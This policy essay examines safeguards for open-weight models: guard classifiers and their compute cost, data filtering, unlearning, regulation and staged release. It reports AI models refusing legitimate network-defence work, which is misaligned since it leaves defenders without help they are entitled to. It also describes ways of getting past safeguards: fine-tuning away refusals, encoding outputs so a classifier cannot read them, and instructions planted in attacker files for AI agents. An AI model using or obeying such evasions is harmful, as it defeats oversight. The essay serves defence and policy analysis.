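Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model, but it can also weaken the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in previously fairly safe models. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records could cause this without noticing.

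An external classifier has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model does not alter it. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes a model's internal safeguards, while controls that a platform runs outside the model can persist. A provider can also keep the classifier when it switches to another model, although it should retest the classifier's accuracy.

Hosts that let customers fine-tune models have a harder problem, because a malicious customer could train a model to answer in a private code that an output classifier probably couldn't decode. Guard models already do badly on answers to encoded requests. These hosts would need to check the training examples as well as the fine-tuned model's answers.

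### The cost in computing and delay

A small guard model needs little hardware to set up. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* reports that the classifier is a download of about 7 gigabytes and runs in about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some free online notebooks provide. Mistral does not host the classifier, so each provider has to run its own copy.

The extra computing depends mostly on the size of the main model. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, needs about 6 billion. Suppose a question and its answer are each 500 tokens long. The input check reads the question and the output check reads both, which makes 1,500 tokens in total:

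| Main model | Computing for the answer | Computing for the two checks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 trillion operations | 9 trillion | 15% |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 trillion operations | 9 trillion | 56% |

These estimates leave out the text of the policy and assume one question per check, so each extra rule that needs its own call adds more computation. Anthropic's first practical classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, which is in the same range. The burden is therefore heaviest for businesses that use small models, often to save money.

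Delay depends more on how the provider arranges the checks. Shieldstral outputs only one token, so most of its work is processing its input, which graphics chips do quickly. Holding back an answer until it is complete causes a longer wait. A provider can avoid that by checking the answer in pieces as the model generates it, but users will then see some text before the classifier has checked the rest. Mistral's guide gives no timings, so a provider would have to measure the delay on its own machines.

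### What large platforms apply by default

Open-weight models often come with less protection than closed ones. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that most closed models offered over the internet include some built-in safety mechanism, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Developers using open models must more often find and connect safety tools themselves, and these tools often do not work together.

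The large platforms also differ. Ansari's September 2026 comparison describes Amazon's Guardrails as a paid, configurable filter for customers of its Bedrock service, with set harm categories and adjustable thresholds. OpenAI's Moderation API is free, but developers have to send it the content. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, so customers don't have to install anything.

Optional paid filters are a weak protection against public risks, because the customers who most need a filter may be the least willing to buy one, and a customer planning misuse won't. A host could instead run a basic check for severe harms on every request and sell adjustable filters for everything else. A free shared classifier would make this cheaper, although the host would still pay for the computing.

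### Safeguards built into the weights

Because a private user can leave out any external check, developers also try to make the weights safer. They can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. They can also train the model to forget a subject or to resist later attempts to restore that knowledge.

Moonshot used the first method on Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, Moonshot removed cyber-related data both from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

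| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limits of cyber capability. By its own test it succeeded, because the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one does not. That aim was modest, since an attacker who used Kimi K3 in the summer now has a much better tool.

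The small effect is unsurprising because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model this good at programming can probably work out many attacks without being trained on them. For this reason, Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an unsolved case for data filtering.

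Results have been better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on biology with both good and harmful uses. The models kept their general abilities but scored poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of two thousand long books.

Other attempts at filtering training data have failed, including one on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in a study cited by Casper and colleagues. They conclude that the effect seems to last when filtering removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes toxic language or a narrow topic. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Even a model that knew nothing about biological threats could answer questions about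 them when given a textbook or a scientific paper.

Training a finished model to remove knowledge has proved much weaker. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have repeatedly undone such training within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The best of the methods designed to resist this lasted only several hundred steps when outside testers attacked them. *TamperBench* (2026) was created because researchers' tests of these defences were not comparable. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

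Each safeguard therefore fails against a different person:

| Safeguard | How a private user gets around it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| External classifier | Does not run it | Wrong refusals, which a provider can correct |
| Refusal training | Fine-tunes the model, often for only dozens of steps | Wrong refusals, which are harder to correct |
| Training that resists tampering | Fine-tunes for longer | Often some loss of knowledge and fluency |
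| Filtered training data | Supplies the missing knowledge, by training or in the prompt | Everyone loses the knowledge, including defenders |

Even 10,000 steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material may be harder, though nobody yet knows how much that slows people down. It could be a serious barrier for a novice, but a trained biologist might already have the papers.

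### What the rules ask of developers

Most rules for advanced AI apply when a developer trains a model and barely cover how people later run it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that this threshold excludes computing used to run the model. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but revoked the order that set it, and Britain's approach is still voluntary.

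Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of models that do pose systemic risk to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks. It does not prescribe a classifier or any other particular safeguard.

A sensible reading of that duty would have developers of open-weight models test the weights with every removable safeguard switched off and after an attempt at harmful fine-tuning. Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported on fine-tuning attacks carried out before release.

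Public safety information is especially scarce for Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases from nine companies and found safety results for 31, only nine of which had results at or before launch. The companies may have run private tests, but a host that wants to offer one of these models usually has to test it itself to learn how much an external classifier must catch.

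In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of tools that use AI to generate or alter malware and limiting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA. If regulators treated publishing weights as an export, Chinese developers would have a legal reason to filter training data as Moonshot did. A classifier on the developer's servers would not be enough, because people could download the weights and run them without it.

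None of these measures requires hosts to screen requests, although hosts are where a classifier is hardest for users to avoid. Such a requirement would be practical insofar as the technology exists: Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible controls on running models, including output filters, already have a basis in commercial products. But these controls depend on a cooperative company, and none is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself. Customers could also move to a host in a country without the requirement.

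### When filters push people to unrestricted models

A filter that refuses legitimate work gives people a reason to stop using the filtered model. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article from the security group Cisco Talos, argues that this is happening to teams that defend computer networks. They need AI models to explain malicious code and working attacks, but these requests look much like an attacker's. When a model refuses, the analyst has to do the job by hand, sometimes during an attack.

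Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, which had to switch to GLM 5.2 to investigate its July 2026 break-in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the team was working through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and that it kept the evidence away from outside companies by running the model itself. Bianco points out that Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because hosting open models is its business, so most security teams would have lost more time.

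One well-documented incident shows that the problem is real, but it doesn't show how many teams have switched models. Bianco also claims that open models have closed most of the gap with closed models in reasoning ability, so teams lose less by switching. That is plausible for analysing malware, but a team that needs the strongest model will still want a closed one.

Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, and to have either a fallback or a main model that does not refuse. Hugging Face more cautiously recommended keeping safeguards on hosted systems and having a vetted model ready for work those systems reject. The fallback can still have an external check. A team could give a policy-conditioned classifier a rule that permits malware analysis but blocks commands that would send data outside the company. This would be useful because files left by an attacker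 may contain instructions meant for the AI agent that reads them.

Hosts can also reduce the pressure to leave by relaxing the classifier for individual security teams whose identity they have checked. A developer that filters training data can't make such exceptions, so defenders get the weaker model too.

Attackers have the same alternatives and fewer reasons to avoid them. Lawfare describes freely available models as already extremely useful for organising several kinds of cyberattack. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. The agency explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

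Those two sources of models need different responses. Resold access still runs through the original company's servers, so its classifier screens the requests, and the company can close the reseller's account if it identifies the reseller. Open models may run on private machines, where no classifier applies, or with a host that could install one. The agency did not say how common each source was. It said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Its report is therefore good evidence that unscreened models make attacks cheaper and faster, but weaker evidence that strict filters elsewhere drove attackers to those models, because low prices would attract attackers anyway.

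### Does a good shared classifier make open release safer?

François and colleagues argue that openness can improve safety. Outsiders can inspect open models and tools, communities can adapt them to their own languages and needs, and developers keep control of the whole system when a vendor changes its model. They think safety depends at least as much on the system around a model as on the model itself, so better free tools should lead to safer products. Although their report came from a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University organised to advance open approaches, the argument is sound for businesses that want to behave well but lack the means.

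The opposing worry is false assurance. A developer might publish a model with an excellent classifier, report that the pair refuses nearly all dangerous requests, and treat the release as safe. That result would hold only for people who kept the classifier, and many people remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

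How much a shared classifier reduces misuse depends on where people go after a refusal. Let *q* be the share of harmful requests that reach a screened host, *r* the classifier's recall, and *d* the share of blocked requests that people then complete on an unscreened copy. The share that the classifier really prevents is

prevented = *q* × *r* × (1 − *d*)

If 90% of harmful requests go to screened hosts and the classifier's recall is 90%, it blocks 81% of all harmful requests. If people complete half of the blocked requests elsewhere (*d* = 0.5), it prevents only about 41%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *d*. It is probably low for people acting on impulse and high for organised criminals, who can afford the machines and expertise. If that is right, the classifier would prevent a larger share of incidents than of serious harm. For a closed model, *d* is lower because there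 is no unscreened copy of the same model to move to.

Hosts of open-weight models should run a shared classifier, since it stops some misuse and protects honest customers from their own mistakes. But a developer deciding whether to publish weights should count only the safeguards that a hostile user would find hard to remove. If the model alone could give serious help with a biological weapon, even a good classifier does not make its weights safe to publish.

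External checks can still apply after a model has produced its output. Someone who makes abuse images on a private computer may later upload them to a service that screens images, and someone who designs a dangerous organism may have to order DNA from a company that screens orders. These checks work whichever model the person used, but they can't stop harm that doesn't involve such a service.

A developer can also use a classifier before releasing the weights, while the model runs only on its own servers. Casper and colleagues recommend opening access in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and adjust their plans. Moonshot has left short gaps between launching a model and publishing its weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026),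 a joint test by the British and American government institutes. The gap for K3.1 Pro was at most twelve days. A longer gap would give the developer time to study the requests its classifier flagged and, if they revealed a dangerous ability, to retrain the model or withhold the weights, which it cannot recall once people have downloaded them.
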